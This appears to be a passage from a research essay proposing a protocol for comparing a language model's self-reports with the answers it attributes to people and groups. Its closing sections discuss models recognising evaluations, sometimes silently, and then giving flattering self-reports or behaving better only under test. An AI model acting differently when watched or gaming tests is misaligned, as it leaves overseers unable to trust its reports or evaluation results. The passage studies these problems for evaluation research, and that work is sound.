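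Even with identical prompts, a comparison between two versions of a model may not be fair. When Galarnyk and colleagues asked eleven models about moral rules drawn from online confessions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were the furthest from the human annotators' and Llama 3.1 8B's were the second closest. When the prompt described the answer options in a table, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose to fourth closest and Llama 3.1 8B fell to last. An apparent change between versions may therefore come from a new sensitivity to formatting.

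### A workable protocol

No single gap can separate these possibilities, but a set of matched questions could. A researcher would put the same item to a model about four subjects. For an item on honesty, the questions might be:

| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| The model itself | How many times out of ten would you tell the truth when a lie would be easier? |
| AI in general | How many times out of ten would capable AI systems in general do so? |
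| People in general | What number would people in general give if asked this about themselves? |
| A named group | What number would accountants give if asked this about themselves? |

If G is the answer about AI in general and P is the answer about people in general, the voiced-attributed gap splits into three parts:

A − S = (G − S) + (P − G) + (A − P)

The brackets show how much the answer changes when the subject moves from the model to AI in general, from AI to people, and from people to accountants. Only the last change is specific to accountants.

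The procedure would have six steps:

1. Choose items with recent survey data for the group and a matching test of the model's behaviour. Include neutral items as well as sensitive ones, and an invented group.
2. Ask each question in a separate conversation, in several wordings and with the options in both orders.
3. Collect single answers many times over, and also ask for a distribution. For accountants, this is the percentage who would choose each option. For the model, it is how often it would give each answer if asked repeatedly.
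4. Measure how often the model tells the truth when a lie would be easier, with enough repetitions to know how noisy the result is.
5. Settle the analysis in advance and test it on new items. Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompts on one part of their data, recorded their predictions, and then scored the rest once. Three of the predicted results failed to appear.
6. Report every answer and the coverage for each subject, not just the gap.

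To look for suppressed knowledge, the researcher would add a persona prompt that tells the model to answer as an accountant.

The wording of the last two questions in the table matters because people may exaggerate their honesty in a survey. A model asked how accountants *behave* could therefore give a lower number than the survey and still be right. If the model is asked how accountants would *answer*, its number can fairly be compared with the survey's.

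The next table uses invented numbers to show what the protocol could reveal. In every row, the model's own answer is that it would tell the truth 9 times out of 10, and the answer it attributes to accountants is 5, so the gap is always 4 points.

| Diagnosis | AI in general | People in general | Accountants' survey answer | Model's measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 9 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
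| Stereotype of accountants | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Low opinion of everybody | 9 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Flattering self-report | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Justified confidence in itself | 6 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The third row assumes that people in general would also answer 8 in a survey, so the model underestimates everyone, not just accountants. The last two rows differ only in the measured behaviour, so the model's answers alone, however many a researcher collects, can't show whether its high self-rating is accurate.

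The distributions separate another pair of faults. Suppose 58% of accountants say in a survey that they have lied to a client. A model estimates 60%, but when it plays 100 accountants, 95 of them say they have lied. Its belief about accountants is accurate, and the exaggeration comes from the way it simulates them. (These numbers are invented too.)

### Objections to using it

Nobody has agreed how large the gap should be. Its correct size depends on the question and the group, and a developer could reduce it to zero by having the model attribute its own values to everyone. Developers therefore can't set a target for the gap, but they can set one for the attribution error or for the accuracy of self-reports.

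The dependence on wording is harder to remove. Even Dzega and colleagues' three sets of instructions, which meant the same thing, produced significantly different scores on two of the eight scales, and some individual models varied on up to five. Asking in several wordings measures this variation but doesn't remove it. If two wordings of the same question differ by 0.5 points, a 0.3-point change in the gap from one version to the next is not evidence of a real change.

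Surveys also go out of date. Galarnyk and colleagues tested their models in August 2024 against human answers from November 2019 to May 2020. If opinion had shifted between those dates, a model that reflected the shift would have looked wrong. Naming the year in the question would help, as would comparing the model with two rounds of the same survey. If the model's answer lies beyond the newer round in the direction opinion was moving, the answer may be current rather than exaggerated.

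A developer could also train a model on the evaluation's questions, and the model might learn to reproduce the published survey results and give modest answers about itself without becoming more accurate about anything else. New questions offer some protection, because a model that does well on the published questions and poorly on new ones has probably learned the test's answers. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the improvement didn't spread broadly to other kinds of behaviour. But new human surveys are expensive, and one reason for using the gap was to avoid that expense.

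The most serious difficulty is that models increasingly recognise evaluations. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes silently, and expects later versions always to be aware unless OpenAI changes course. Silent awareness would be especially troublesome because a researcher couldn't find it by reading the model's reasoning and discard the affected answers.

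The gap could be distorted if a model recognises when it is being tested. "Would you lie under pressure?" sounds like a test, while "What do Egyptians think about divorce?" sounds like an ordinary request. The model might improve its answers about itself and leave its answers about Egyptians alone, so the gap would widen from one version to the next even if its behaviour and its picture of Egyptians stayed the same. It might also behave better during the behavioural tests, which would make a flattering self-report appear accurate. Blandfort and Pawar say their controls can't detect this, so the good behaviour of some frontier models in their tests may partly reflect the models recognising that they were being tested.

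OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar concession about its alignment tests. A note added six days after publication says that the "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

Researchers can make a test less obvious by putting only one item in each conversation. Dzega and colleagues cite a study in which models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 gave more socially desirable answers once they had seen enough personality questions to infer that they were taking a test. Researchers could also embed the questions in ordinary tasks, such as editing a report on Egyptian public opinion. For behaviour, the best comparison is with normal use. OpenAI has tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding tool. Outside researchers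 rarely have such records, so they can't easily tell whether a model's favourable description of itself holds when nobody is testing it.
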